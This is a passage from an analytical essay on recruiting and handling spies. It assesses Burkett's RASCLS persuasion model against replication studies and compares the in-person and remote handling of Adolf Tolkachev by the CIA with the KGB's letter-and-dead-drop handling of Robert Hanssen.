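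Burkett prefers to ask how much influence the officer has, and judges it by what the agent does. The signs include those described earlier, such as disclosing sub-sources, as well as whether the agent puts some subjects off limits and whether they knowingly pass on material that would get them into trouble. Most of these appear in the agent's reporting, so an officer who rarely met the agent could still track them. The officer sets the operation's aims and holds the funds, which gives them real power, but they should seldom need to mention it. Burkett concedes one exception, which is that money does give the officer control over an agent who works only for money.

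This is sensible advice for keeping agents, and it agrees with what Bekrenev and Polymeropoulos say about the personal bond. But it isn't necessarily kinder to the agent. Cialdini's "compliance professionals" succeed because they manipulate people without appearing to, and Burkett wants case officers to get better at this. An agent who believes that only the officer understands them faces the same prison sentence as one who spies under threat, and may find it harder to see the danger clearly.

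### Reasons and methods

MICE describes a person's reasons for spying, while RASCLS describes what an officer can do to get that person to agree and to keep working afterwards. Ames was in debt before anyone in the KGB knew his name, so his motive predated anything Cherkashin said to him. A case officer needs both lists, although Burkett presents RASCLS as a replacement for MICE. An officer who knows that an official is in debt still has to work out how to raise the subject, and a year of pleasant lunches may achieve nothing if the official has no reason to spy.

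Most of the American spies in Herbig's data volunteered, so a case officer's use of RASCLS can't explain why they started spying, though it might explain why some of them continued.

A more serious weakness is that Burkett applies the principles to recruitments that had already succeeded. Almost any friendly relationship will show several of them, because somebody paid for a meal, somebody knew more about something, and the two had interests in common. Testing whether the principles make a difference would require comparing successful recruitments with failed ones to see whether officers used the principles more in the successes, but the article includes no failures. Burkett also says that the model makes Ana Montes and Kim Philby, the SIS officer who spied for Moscow, easier to understand, but doesn't work through either case.

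Ames is also an awkward example because he was trained to recruit agents himself, though his superiors had rated him better at handling existing agents than at finding new ones. These methods may work even on someone who knows them, or he may have needed very little persuading, which is roughly what he said himself.

### How far the experiments reach

Burkett counts it as an advantage of RASCLS over MICE that it draws on decades of experiments in social psychology. But in most of those experiments, researchers asked people for small things. The 1975 study of the door-in-the-face technique is an unusually well-tested example.

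Cialdini's assistants approached students walking alone across the Arizona State University campus and asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. They first asked one group of students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as a kind of big brother or sister to one of the delinquents, and asked about the zoo after the students refused. They first asked a second group for a different favor, about as small as the zoo trip, to test whether being asked twice was enough to make people agree. They asked a third group only about the zoo.

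The experiment involved 72 students, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. If the three groups were equal in size, the first produced only about five more volunteers than either of the others, a difference that might easily have been due to chance.

In *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) therefore repeated the experiment with the same requests and 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. The table shows the percentage who agreed to the zoo trip.

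| What people heard first | Arizona, 1975 | Cologne, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The large request, which they refused | 54.1 | 51.3 |
| A different small request | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Nothing | 33.3 | 37.9 |

The two studies produced very similar results, although they were run 45 years apart and on different continents. In Cologne, agreement was 13 percentage points higher when people had first refused the large request than when they were asked only about the zoo. A gap of that size would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if the large request made no difference. The sample was mostly students and mostly women (317 of the 410), and it included only people willing to stop and talk to a stranger. Still, the finding has held up better than many in its field. SPSP reports that a large group of psychologists tried in 2015 to repeat a set of social psychology findings and succeeded with no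 more than a quarter. Their report appeared two years after Burkett's article, and it makes "decades of experiments" a less reliable foundation than it must have seemed at the time.

Across the whole literature the effect is smaller. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) combined 89 comparisons of whether people said yes and 53 of whether they then did what they had agreed to. The average correlation was .14 for saying yes and .08 for following through. A correlation of .14 is roughly the difference between 43 and 57 people in a hundred saying yes, and .08 is roughly the difference between 46 and 54 following through. The technique has less effect on whether people act, which is what an intelligence service needs them to do.

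The telephone directory is closer to a related technique, foot-in-the-door, in which people agree to a small request before hearing a larger one. An older meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that this effect was small too, at .17 in the best conditions. Both techniques worked only if the request would help other people. Door-in-the-face also needed the second request to follow soon after the first. The effect of foot-in-the-door depended instead on whether people received an incentive for the first request, which matters here because case officers often pay for the first document.

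These conditions make it hard to apply the results to espionage. Taking delinquents to the zoo is an afternoon's good deed, while passing secrets is a crime that can get someone killed. A target also usually has months between requests to think it over. An officer can present spying as a way to help others, and Popov may well have felt that he was helping the peasants, but it is harder to imagine that Ames felt he was helping others.

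The experiments test one technique, once, between strangers, whereas a case officer has months, can use all six principles, and works on someone chosen because they already seem likely to agree. The combined effect might be much larger than the effects seen on campus, but these studies don't measure it. They give decent support to the idea that the way someone asks can sway people who are undecided, but they don't show that it can turn a loyal official into a spy.

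### Words and presence

Scarcity and commitment depend least on the officer being physically present. An officer can set a deadline as well by letter as in person. If Cialdini is right, written commitments may even bind people more strongly than spoken ones, so a relationship conducted in text could have an advantage.

Most of the other principles can also appear in writing. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports six of Cialdini's seven principles in a collection of misleading claims. The seven include unity, the sense of belonging to the same group, which he added later. Only reciprocity was missing, which the study explains by noting that reciprocity develops over an exchange between people, while the collection consisted of single claims. It could therefore develop in a correspondence. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports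 commitment, authority, social proof and liking in language models' replies about religion, though finding a principle in a text does not show that it changed anyone's mind.

Burkett nevertheless ties three of the principles, including reciprocation and authority, to the officer's physical presence. Sharing food and drink to encourage reciprocation requires meeting in person, but officers can offer other favours, such as advice or help with an application, by message. Officers convey authority through dress and props that help them look like the official or successful businessperson they claim to be. A website or letterhead can support the same claim, but a cautious target knows these are easy to fake.

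Burkett makes the claim most strongly for the third principle, social proof, calling the officer's presence the "ultimate social proof". The label is odd, since one employee of a service is hardly independent evidence of what other people do. But the officer's presence may still persuade the agent because it shows that someone else is sharing the risk, which a message from an office in another country cannot show.

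Liking is the principle for which it is hardest to tell whether the recruiter and the target must meet in person. Burkett expects liking to grow with repeated meetings, but does not say what about Kisevalter reminded Popov of his brother. If it was his way of talking, it might have come across by telephone, and if it was his face, by video call. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect*, a study of why people agree to requests, counts video calls as face-to-face contact because each person can see the other's face. By that definition, a video call could preserve some of what Burkett credits to presence, though it could not replace the meal.

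Ames's first two months as a spy relied more on paper than the story of Cherkashin's persuasion suggests. Of the five things a meeting can do, proving who was behind the offer was the easiest, because Ames had walked into the embassy himself. He proved his own identity with the directory page. When he returned on 15 May, the KGB had an officer meet him in a private room, where it could observe him and avoid a recorded line, but the officer still gave the KGB's answer in a note. The money and documents changed hands in person, through Chuvakhin. The CIA had approved Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin because it thought Ames was assessing the diplomat as a possible agent. The only evidence that anyone calmed Ames's fears in those weeks is Cherkashin's word.

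## Adolf Tolkachev: a volunteer assessed by letter and handled in person

Adolf Tolkachev, a Moscow radar engineer, offered himself to the CIA in January 1977. He waited fourteen months for a telephone call and almost two years for a meeting, whereas Aldrich Ames had the KGB's answer a month after he walked into the Soviet embassy. Tolkachev then became one of the most productive agents the CIA has ever had. His case officers met him face to face in Moscow, where the KGB routinely followed them.

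*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) is the main insider account, written by a retired CIA officer from the agency's operational files. Tolkachev shared an open office with 24 colleagues at an institute that designed radar for military aircraft. He earned about 350 roubles a month, roughly three times the average Soviet salary, and lived 400 metres from the US embassy. The Soviet authorities had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp, and he told at least one case officer that this was a key reason for his spying. He had once thought of writing and posting dissident leaflets, but decided it would be useless and that his top secret clearance gave him something better to offer.

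### Seven approaches

Tolkachev made his first approach at a petrol station that diplomats used. He asked the driver of a car with American plates whether he was American, and left a folded note on the seat. The driver happened to be the CIA's chief in Moscow. In the note, Tolkachev asked for a confidential talk with a suitable official and included sketches of two possible meeting places.

Headquarters decided not to reply. The note gave no name and no sign that its writer had access to secrets, so it could easily have come from a dangle. The Moscow officers also had other operations planned, and the incoming Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, was about to visit. Tolkachev tried again on 3 February and two weeks later. In his third note he said he understood the fear of a provocation, and that he had left out details about himself because he did not know how the Americans would handle his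 letters. The chief was impressed and asked for permission to respond, but headquarters refused. In May Tolkachev banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him.

Headquarters soon had more reasons for caution. The KGB arrested two CIA agents in Moscow that year, according to Macmillan's *Our Spies Are Dying*, and the CIA had to bring two case officers home. Dujmovic (2016), reviewing *The Billion Dollar Spy*, journalist David Hoffman's book on the case, says the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, thought little of human spies and kept the Moscow officers inactive. *America's Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy 2015), another review of the book, repeats an older explanation, that James Angleton, a former counterintelligence chief, had taught a generation of officers to trust nobody who came to them from the KGB's side.

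In December 1977 Tolkachev gave a letter to a stranger he had seen getting out of an American car at a market. This one contained two typed pages on the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. The new Moscow chief, Gus Hathaway, wanted to answer it. Headquarters agreed provisionally but changed its mind in January, because the Soviets had just expelled an American official and it considered the sample interesting but unlikely to do the Soviet Union "grave damage".

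The Pentagon then happened to send the CIA a memo asking for this kind of information. On 16 February 1978 Tolkachev handed Hathaway a note describing a "vicious circle". He was afraid to put his identity on paper, and the CIA was afraid to contact him without it. The note gave his telephone number without the last two digits. He then stood in a bus queue holding two pieces of plywood with a digit on each, while Hathaway's wife drove past and wrote them down.

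This time headquarters agreed. John Guilsher, a case officer who spoke fluent Russian, rang on 26 and 28 February, but Tolkachev's wife answered both times. On 1 March Tolkachev made his seventh approach, with eleven handwritten pages that included his name, address and job, and said he would give up if this failed too. Guilsher spoke to him on 5 March, from a telephone box at the Bolshoi Theatre. He told Tolkachev that the right people had his material and that his security was intact.

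Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and SIS, had similar trouble in 1960. Over several months he gave letters to two American students, a British businessman and a Canadian one before he opened a channel through Greville Wynne, a British businessman. In *The spy who loved us*, Weiner attributes this to the CIA having almost nobody in Moscow to hear him, with no station chief and no officer who spoke Russian. By 1977 it had both, and Tolkachev found the chief on his first attempt, but he still had to make the CIA believe him.

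### Assessment on paper

The CIA spent the rest of 1978 assessing Tolkachev without meeting him. Its best evidence was the intelligence he supplied. The "grave damage" test was crude but reasonable, because a service running a dangle will give away genuine papers, as Serov warned his own officers, but is unlikely to give away papers that would seriously weaken its air force. However, an honest volunteer who is careful about what he puts in a first letter may fail the test, and the CIA nearly lost Tolkachev that way.

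Royden does not explain how the evaluators checked the December pages. The clearest check came in March 1979, when a senior military recipient reported that everything from the source matched what satellite photographs and intercepted communications had already shown, and that the new material would hurt the Soviets. A case officer had met Tolkachev by then, so this check confirmed the decision to trust him only after it had been made.

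In May 1978 the CIA's handwriting experts studied one of Tolkachev's notes. They described an intelligent, self-disciplined and observant man who might sometimes "plow ahead" indiscreetly, and who seemed psychologically equipped to be a useful agent. Royden calls the report accurate and even prophetic. But the experts could have inferred much of it from what the notes said, since Tolkachev drew maps and planned his own signals. The KGB would have wanted the same qualities in a dangle, so the analysis could not help the CIA decide whose agent he was. At best, it helped show whether he could cope with life as an agent.

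The letters were a better test. On 24 August Guilsher phoned Tolkachev and sent him to a dead drop near his flat. A builder's dirty mitten there contained questions about his work, materials for secret writing, three innocent-looking letters already written out, and a one-time pad. The pad was a list of random numbers for encoding messages that only someone with an identical copy can decode. Tolkachev wrote invisible messages on the backs of the letters and posted them. All three reached the CIA in September. Someone, presumably the Soviet authorities, had opened every one and missed the hidden writing.

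The messages described a new airborne radar system, test results and work on aiming weapons, and mentioned 91 pages of notes that he wanted to hand over. They persuaded senior managers that he was genuine. They also showed that he could follow complicated instructions alone and without training. The samples could not show this because he had prepared them in his own way.

Ben Fischer, a former CIA historian, later argued that the case was a KGB deception. One of his points was that Tolkachev's institute was too far from his flat for him to photograph documents at home at lunchtime, as he said he did. Dujmovic replies that Hoffman, once a correspondent in Moscow, showed that the trip was easy. A stronger objection to Fischer's theory is that it is hard to think of a deception that would have justified handing over such valuable material. By December 1979 the material had led the US Air Force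 to reverse course on an electronics package worth millions of dollars, and the CIA estimated in a 1980 memo that the Soviets would need eight to ten years to replace the technology Tolkachev had given away.

### Headquarters against Hathaway

After headquarters agreed to answer Tolkachev, it disagreed with Hathaway about how to run him. Hathaway wanted an officer to meet Tolkachev in Moscow, but headquarters chose the dead drop and letters as the "safest" course. This was close to its normal practice. Rob Richer, a former senior CIA officer, told The Cipher Brief that the agency would recruit Soviets abroad, train them and send them home, where "they would never see a face".

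Aleksandr Ogorodnik, a Soviet diplomat codenamed TRIGON, shows how well running an agent without meeting him could work. The CIA recruited him in Latin America, in 1973 according to CIA's *TRIGON* and in January 1974 according to CIA's *Fountain Pen Concealment*. Officers there could meet him in a safe house, photograph the documents he brought and train him. One of them recalled on CNN (2016) that the big question was whether they could handle him at all once he went home. He returned to Moscow in October 1974 and got a job that let him read secret cables between the foreign ministry and its embassies. His case officer, Martha Peterson, ran him for nearly two years through signals, radio messages and dead drops, and never met him. But other officers had assessed, recruited and trained him in person before he left. With Tolkachev, headquarters wanted to use the same methods to begin the relationship.

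Hathaway got his meeting because of Tolkachev's letters. On New Year's Day 1979, when the CIA expected the KGB to be less alert, Guilsher and Tolkachev walked the freezing streets for 40 minutes. Tolkachev handed over the 91 pages, and Guilsher gave him some money as a sign of good faith. Guilsher noted that Tolkachev was strikingly calm and probably one of the few sober Russians in Moscow that day.

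The CIA still expected to use dead drops for some of the work. In April Tolkachev objected in writing that an officer had to be free of surveillance to fill a dead drop, just as for a meeting, so the risk was the same and a meeting achieved more. He also said he preferred meetings "psychologically", because a package might fall into the wrong hands and the documents inside could lead back to him. Hathaway agreed, and headquarters eventually did too. From then on, the CIA handled Tolkachev almost entirely in person. Konovalov and Sokolov had described the same problem on the Soviet side, where some agents did not trust dead drops or secret writing, and officers had to meet those who could supply documents.

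Tolkachev's argument leaves out an advantage of dead drops, which is that watchers who follow an officer to one find a package rather than the agent. That would matter a good deal for most agents, but it mattered less for Tolkachev because his institute's library recorded who had signed out each secret document. A package of photographs of those documents might have identified him almost as quickly as his face.

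### Six years of meetings

Hoffman counts 21 meetings over six years, the usual figure, and says none were detected. Royden's wording suggests slightly more, with several in the second half of 1979 and over 20 in the next five years. The first meeting lasted 40 minutes and the second 15. If all 21 had been as long as the first, they would add up to 14 hours. Tolkachev and the CIA therefore held much of their conversation on paper, in notes of up to several dozen pages that they exchanged when they met.

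Meeting Tolkachev in person took hours of preparation. David Rolph, who took over from Guilsher in 1980, described one such evening in Spyscape's *The Billion-Dollar Spy*. He arrived at the embassy with his wife as if for a dinner party, then left disguised as a technician whom the KGB seldom followed. His wife and the real technician sat in silence for six hours in a flat where the KGB might be listening. Rolph spent hours checking that nobody was following him, and would have gone home if he had seen anyone.

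Tolkachev gave his CIA officers film as well as notes, and they gave him cameras, money and forged documents. He photographed documents at home in his lunch hour with an ordinary 35 mm camera clamped to a chair, and in June 1980 he delivered almost 200 rolls at once. The CIA forged a clean copy of his library sign-out card, which he swapped for the real one to hide how much he had borrowed. It also forged a copy of his building pass, so that he could leave one pass at the library and walk out with the other. The CIA got the colour of the forged pass wrong twice, and he tore a piece off his real pass to help them match it. The institute had already introduced a new design by the time he reported using the forgery successfully, in December 1982.

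Tolkachev and the CIA argued about money for years. In 1979 the CIA's director approved rouble payments worth almost $100,000. Tolkachev replied that by "six figures" he had meant six zeroes. He had heard on the radio that a Soviet pilot's defection with his MiG-25 would cost the Soviets $3 billion in new equipment, and he thought information on that equipment was worth several million dollars. At the next meeting he accepted more than 100,000 roubles, over twenty years' salary, and admitted that his demands had been unrealistic. He said he didn't need the money but wanted it as proof that the CIA valued his work. In a note that April, he had written that payment mattered more to him as "the evaluation of the significance and the importance of my work" than as cash.

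The CIA and Tolkachev settled on a salary equal to the US President's for 1979 and higher for later years, with most of it held for him in an account that paid 8.75 percent interest. Tolkachev then asked for the interest in roubles at the black market rate, which was more than four times the official one. The CIA agreed, but worried that sudden wealth would give him away, so it sent people to antique shops in seven Western cities to look for old Russian jewellery that he could say he had inherited. He was largely indifferent to money, though he did buy a car and a country house.

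In MICE terms, Tolkachev combined ideology with a strong wish for recognition, and he treated money partly as a measure of that recognition. An officer who had read only his demand for millions might have taken him for a mercenary. He withdrew the demand at a meeting, but his notes had explained his motives well before then.

Tolkachev began asking for a suicide pill in April 1979, writing that he did not want to "carry on a conversation with organs of the KGB". The CIA's director refused. In June 1980 Tolkachev appealed to the director by letter. He explained that the sign-out cards would make him the first suspect in any inquiry, and that killing himself could keep the KGB from learning how much he had passed on. Royden does not say that the director relented, only that Tolkachev later had a pill he "had obtained". Spyscape and an article in The Cipher Brief report that the CIA supplied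 it.

Most of his other requests were for his teenage son, Oleg, who knew nothing of his father's spying. He asked for rock music with the lyrics written out, headphones, a Walkman, drawing pens and books on architecture. For himself he wanted medicines, and razor blades because the Soviet ones were unpleasant. By January 1985 the list had grown so long that he suggested the CIA hire someone full time to deal with it, at his expense. Burkett would call these favours reciprocation. They carried some risk, because Oleg might ask where the things came from. The CIA turned down a request for English-language materials for this reason.

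The CIA had worried that Tolkachev might not accept Rolph as his new case officer, but he did so without hesitation. He had chosen his cause before he knew anyone at the CIA. Polymeropoulos's agent, who said he was spying for his case officer rather than for the US government, might have found the change harder.

### Betrayal from inside the CIA

In early 1983 the CIA briefed Edward Lee Howard, a new officer due to go to Moscow, on the Tolkachev case. It dismissed him that April, after he failed to satisfy security investigators. According to press accounts, he contacted the KGB in Austria in September 1984 and met its officers again in Vienna in April 1985. Rolph says Howard did not know Tolkachev's name but knew his institute and his apartment building, and few people could have matched both. Ames also gave the KGB Tolkachev's name in 1985, so Tolkachev would probably have been caught even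 without Howard.

The KGB arrested Tolkachev at a fake traffic stop as he drove back from his country house. A photograph published by WILL is dated 9 June 1985. Four days later, someone opened a window in his flat, the signal that he was ready to meet. His case officer checked for surveillance, found none, and walked into an ambush of more than a dozen KGB men. The officer was carrying five miniature cameras, thousands of roubles, gum medicine and 40 drawing pens for Oleg. The Soviets executed Tolkachev in 1986.

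If the date on the photograph is right, the KGB must have arranged the signal. It had done something similar to Peterson in July 1977, when she filled a dead drop for Ogorodnik more than three weeks after he had killed himself in custody. A signal by window or radio schedule can show that someone knows the agreed code, but not that the agent is still free.

A leak from inside the CIA also exposed Ogorodnik. Karl Koecher, who worked for the agency as a translator and secretly for Czech intelligence, had learned of Ogorodnik's first dealings with the Americans. Ogorodnik never met his Moscow case officer, while Tolkachev met his at least 21 times. Impersonal communication protects an agent from surveillance in the street, but the KGB found both men through leaks.

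### Which functions mattered

In this case, exchanging goods was the most important of the five things a meeting can do. Tolkachev could have left his film in dead drops but refused to, and the CIA's electronic devices couldn't have sent the photographs. The devices' main success came in March 1982, when he used one to send a short message asking for a meeting so that he could complain about the forged pass. A phone can now store and send thousands of photographed pages, so an agent today would have less need to hand over film, though he would still have to get the documents and keep the phone hidden.

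The CIA proved its identity to Tolkachev without a meeting. On the first call, Guilsher introduced himself as "Nikolay", the name Tolkachev had suggested in his last note, so Tolkachev knew that the caller had read it. A KGB officer who had intercepted the note could have used the same name, but Tolkachev had handed it to Hathaway in person.

Meeting in person was more private than using letters or the telephone. Someone had opened Tolkachev's letters, and the telephone in his flat ended up in Oleg's room, where Oleg always answered it. But the two sides put so much in writing that Tolkachev still had papers to hide after their meetings.

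The officers also learned about Tolkachev by watching him. In December 1982 they could see that he was depressed because he was producing less. When a case officer told him that one of his methods for getting documents out was dangerous, he laughed and said, "Everything is dangerous." He kept asking for a bigger camera after the CIA had decided it was too risky. The officers could judge from this how far he would go if nobody restrained him, and they did restrain him. For example, when he offered to lend them his real building pass, the case officer refused because he could not be sure of returning it in time.

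The CIA learned of the most serious thing that happened to Tolkachev only by reading his notes. He had seemed relaxed and happy when he met his case officer in November 1983, after a gap of seven months. But in April, security staff at the institute had asked for a list of everyone with access to information about a fighter's target-recognition system, and he had passed the CIA material on that system a month earlier. He had driven to his country house, burned what he could of his equipment, papers and CIA money, and thrown the charred remains out of the car on the way back. For several days, whenever his boss sent for him, he put the poison pill under his tongue before going in.

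The same episode makes it hard to say how much Tolkachev depended on his case officers to keep him calm. He plainly liked seeing them, and Rolph, who had heard from Guilsher that he liked to talk, spent most of their first meeting listening. But when Tolkachev was most afraid, he had nobody to talk to, because five attempts to meet that autumn failed. He could not come to three of them, and no officer could escape surveillance for the other two. He added a few pages to his notes after each failed attempt, and had calmed down by himself by the time he handed them over.

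## Robert Hanssen: an agent run by letters and dead drops

The KGB repeatedly proposed meeting Robert Hanssen, but he never agreed. It handled him in writing for years, apparently without knowing his name. Adolf Tolkachev, by contrast, persuaded CIA headquarters to hold meetings when it wanted to run him by letter and dead drop.

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, divides his spying into three periods. From November 1979 to the spring of 1981 he sold information to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, for at least $21,000. That ended when his wife found him in the basement reading a message from the GRU. He worked for the KGB from October 1985 to December 1991, and for its successor, the SVR, from 1999 until the FBI arrested him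 on 18 February 2001. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

### What the Russians knew about him

*Statement of FBI Director Louis J. Freeh*, issued the week of the arrest, described the charges against Hanssen. According to the statement, he had never met his Russian handlers face to face or told them his name or where he worked.

The evidence supports the first claim. Hanssen spoke by telephone twice with a KGB officer in the summer of 1986, but there is no sign that he had an arranged meeting with a handler in any of the three periods. He may have come closest to meeting one in May 1988, when a KGB officer reached a dead drop three minutes late and saw a man take down the signal and drive away.

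Hanssen did once approach a Russian officer in person. In July 1993, a year and a half after breaking with the KGB, he stopped a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building. He said he was from the FBI and had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia", and he held out a package about double agents. The officer refused it, and the Russian government protested to Washington, apparently taking Hanssen for a dangle. His anonymous letter to the KGB in 1985 had been far more convincing because it came with secrets the KGB could check.

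Freeh was wrong about the employer. In a letter complaining about his first payment, Hanssen told the GRU that he worked for the FBI, according to the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). The FBI learned that he had spied for the GRU only when he began cooperating after his arrest. He was more careful with the KGB at first, but by 1991 he was giving it FBI inspection reports and wiretap applications. He also told it about his promotions, said he had at least five years left until retirement, and suggested that it recruit his closest friend, whom he named. The KGB almost certainly worked out who employed him, and it could have tried to identify him through the friend.

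Hanssen's handlers may never have tried to identify him. Ehrman (2005), in *Spy Handler*, a review of the memoir by the KGB officer Victor Cherkashin, reports Cherkashin's claim that Hanssen hid his identity from them. Cherkashin retired in 1991, so he is a poor witness for Hanssen's last years of spying, but the FBI agrees with him that Hanssen kept his identity hidden.

### A volunteer who set the terms

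Hanssen approached the KGB himself; it had done nothing to spot him. On 4 October 1985 an envelope from him arrived at the home of Viktor Degtyar, a KGB officer in Washington. Inside was a second envelope addressed to Cherkashin, who was already handling Aldrich Ames. Hanssen had studied the KGB for years and chose Cherkashin for his reputation. He had chosen the KGB over the GRU because he thought it was more professional and paid better.

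The letter asked for $100,000 and named Boris Yuzhin, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, three KGB officers secretly working for the FBI. Any of them might have heard about Hanssen and reported him, so naming them made him safer. It was also strong evidence that he was genuine, because a service running a dangle may give away real papers but is much less likely to sacrifice three of its own agents. The KGB could also check the names, because Ames had supplied the same three in June.

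Hanssen then sent a package of secret documents, some of them originals. On 2 November the KGB left $50,000 under a footbridge that he had chosen, less than five minutes' walk from his house. The KGB had assessed and paid him in under a month, far less time than the CIA took to answer Tolkachev. Hanssen sent his best information at once, he later explained, "so you would take my offer seriously", whereas Tolkachev had held his back until he trusted the CIA.

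Hanssen had already decided to spy, so the KGB did not need to develop or pitch him. It could only bargain over how to stay in touch, and he usually got his way. He rejected its first contact plan. In 1986 it gave him instructions for meeting its officers in Vienna in an emergency. He replied the following year that he would not meet "abroad or here" and that "It must be on my original terms or not at all." Four days after that letter arrived, the KGB left him another $10,000.

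The KGB brought up a meeting again in its letters in 1988 and 1989, and in 2000 the SVR asked Hanssen whether he could meet its officers abroad. He answered that foreign trips would raise too many questions. He wrote that a meeting in the United States would be easy enough to arrange but would reveal who he was, and that his anonymity was his best protection against "betrayal by someone like me".

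### Friendship by letter

The correspondence is known in unusual detail because the FBI obtained it. From 1985, Hanssen sent 27 letters and left 22 packages, while the Russians left 33 packages for him, according to the FBI investigator Stefan Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*. The two sides also exchanged 38 computer diskettes, 26 of them from Hanssen. A typical Russian package contained cash, a message of thanks and a list of questions.

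In its early messages the KGB passed on its chairman's regards, and by 1990 the tone had become personal. When Hanssen was promoted, his handlers told him to take his time and wrote, "We wish You all the very best in Your life and career." In April 1991 they quoted a verse about having no time to "stop and stare". That July they praised "Your superb sense of humor and Your sharp-as-a-razor mind". After he advised the Soviet Union to study how Mayor Richard Daley had run Chicago, they joked that he could open a fortune-telling agency when he retired.

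Hanssen wrote back in the same spirit. He told them that their thanks were "deeply appreciated", called one payment "too generous", and after a long trip in 1991 said he had hurried to send something "so that you would not worry". He asked the translator whether Russian had a good word for "cowpie". These letters show several of Burkett's principles of influence, including liking, authority and reciprocation, none of which required meeting in person.

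Once the two sides had a history, they could also refer to it in their letters to prove who was writing, so they had less need to recognize each other by sight. In 2000 Hanssen thanked the SVR for mentioning details that only his real correspondents would know. Those details assured him that nobody had taken over the channel.

The effect of the flattery is harder to judge. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which interviewed Hanssen at length, attributes his spying to low self-esteem, a wish for recognition, a lifelong fascination with espionage, money, and confidence that he would get away with it. Praise from professional spies suited such a man well, but he had all these motives before the KGB first wrote to him, and he was not easily taken in. When the SVR told him that about $800,000 was waiting for him in Moscow, he replied that both sides knew the money was only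 an accounting entry, and added, "Never patronize at this level."

The case therefore shows that a service can handle an agent remotely, but not that it can develop one that way. Hanssen was a trained counterintelligence officer who knew how to use a dead drop, needed no persuading and chose the service himself. The letters sustained a relationship he had started, so they are very weak evidence that letters could have recruited someone who had never thought of spying.

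### The price and the damage

The KGB and SVR paid Hanssen more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds, about a third of what Ames had received by 1989. In 1985 Hanssen wrote that he had little use for more than $100,000 because he could not spend or bank it without attracting attention. The KGB then sent him three diamonds, worth about $54,000 in all, and he returned two of them for cash.

In exchange he handed over more than 6,000 pages of documents. He exposed dozens of people secretly helping the United States, and the Soviets executed at least three of them, including Motorin and Martynov. Ames shares responsibility for those two deaths. Hanssen also gave away American plans for nuclear war and surveillance programmes that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In May 1989 he revealed that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying for Moscow. The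 KGB warned Bloch by telephone, and the investigation collapsed.

### What the KGB could not see or control

Soviet doctrine allowed officers to meet a good agent only rarely. Konovalov and Sokolov thought that a well-trained, conscientious agent with reliable dead drops could go two years or longer without a meeting. But they considered meetings essential for new agents and for those returning after a long break. Hanssen, however, met nobody when he started spying for the KGB in 1985 or when he returned in 1999.

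The KGB could still tell Hanssen what it wanted by sending questions about particular operations and people, and he often answered them on his next diskette. It had much less influence over how he behaved. The 1970 Soviet manual summarised by The Interpreter says that meetings let an officer exert "moral influence" on an agent, but Hanssen's handlers could only send advice. They warned him to think about the security of his copying and told him they disliked his use of the post, though he kept using it.

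The KGB also could not see how he lived. When it asked how he would explain the diamonds, he said he would claim they came from his grandmother. He kept up to $100,000 at a time in a gym bag in his bedroom closet and put much of the rest into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He bought a Mercedes for a stripper and took her on an official trip to Hong Kong. The CIA had been able to help Tolkachev explain his money because it knew his name, salary and family. The KGB could not do the same for a man it could not identify. Meetings alone would not have solved this, since an agent can lie about money in person too.

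The KGB lost the most through Hanssen's absences. In March 1986 it filled a dead drop, but Hanssen did not come, and it did not hear from him again until the end of June. He had noticed the FBI asking a defector about Cherkashin and wanted to be sure that he himself was safe. He then asked the KGB to get back in touch by advertising an old Dodge for sale in the *Washington Times*, and it did. After August 1986 he broke off contact again, this time for a year.

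In October 1991, with the Soviet Union falling apart, his handlers assured Hanssen that events there would never affect his security. Two months later he stopped spying for them and did not resume for more than seven years. He told investigators that he had felt guilty and had confessed to priests. The Inspector General's office was sceptical, because he also knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new hunt for a mole. The KGB did not know his name, so it could not go and find him and had to wait for his next letter. Even a handler who met him in person, though, might not have changed his mind about the danger.

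### The people at the drops

Each exchange still needed a Russian officer to walk into a park in or near Washington. In 1986 one officer put the package under the wrong corner of the footbridge, which took a letter and another telephone call to sort out. In March 1988 an officer could not check the drop because strangers were in the park. Hanssen himself failed to find one site in the dark and complained that he could not "slog around in inch deep mud" in a business suit.

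In the last period the system nearly broke down. Hanssen left packages that were not collected, and the SVR later explained that trouble around its officers at the end of 1999 had forced it to call off an exchange. By March 2000 he was writing, "I hate silence," and asking his "dear friends" at least to say goodbye. The SVR's next letter was warm and promised to protect him, but he had waited months for it. The SVR could reassure him in writing only when someone was free to deliver the letter.

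Hanssen repeatedly proposed communicating with his handlers electronically. In 1985 he suggested a computer bulletin board, in 1991 a specially equipped computer in a private office, and in 2000 a handheld organiser with wireless internet. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs says his handlers were never interested. Had they agreed, he could have sent most of the documents without anyone entering a park. The cash was harder to move, and the SVR considered a transfer through Zurich very risky because it could not hide where the money came from. An AI system could probably have written the handlers' letters and kept track of the dates, but a person would still have had to put $50,000 under a footbridge.

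### Why he lasted so long

Freeh credited Hanssen's training, and his refusal to meet anyone, for keeping his identity from the Russians. There is some evidence that the same habits also protected him from the FBI, which was watching the people he would have met. The morning after Degtyar received the first package of documents, an FBI surveillance team saw him carry an unusually large black bag into the Soviet embassy. Bloch did hold meetings, and in May 1989, after a telephone call had linked him to a Soviet operative, watchers saw the two men together in Paris and again in Brussels.

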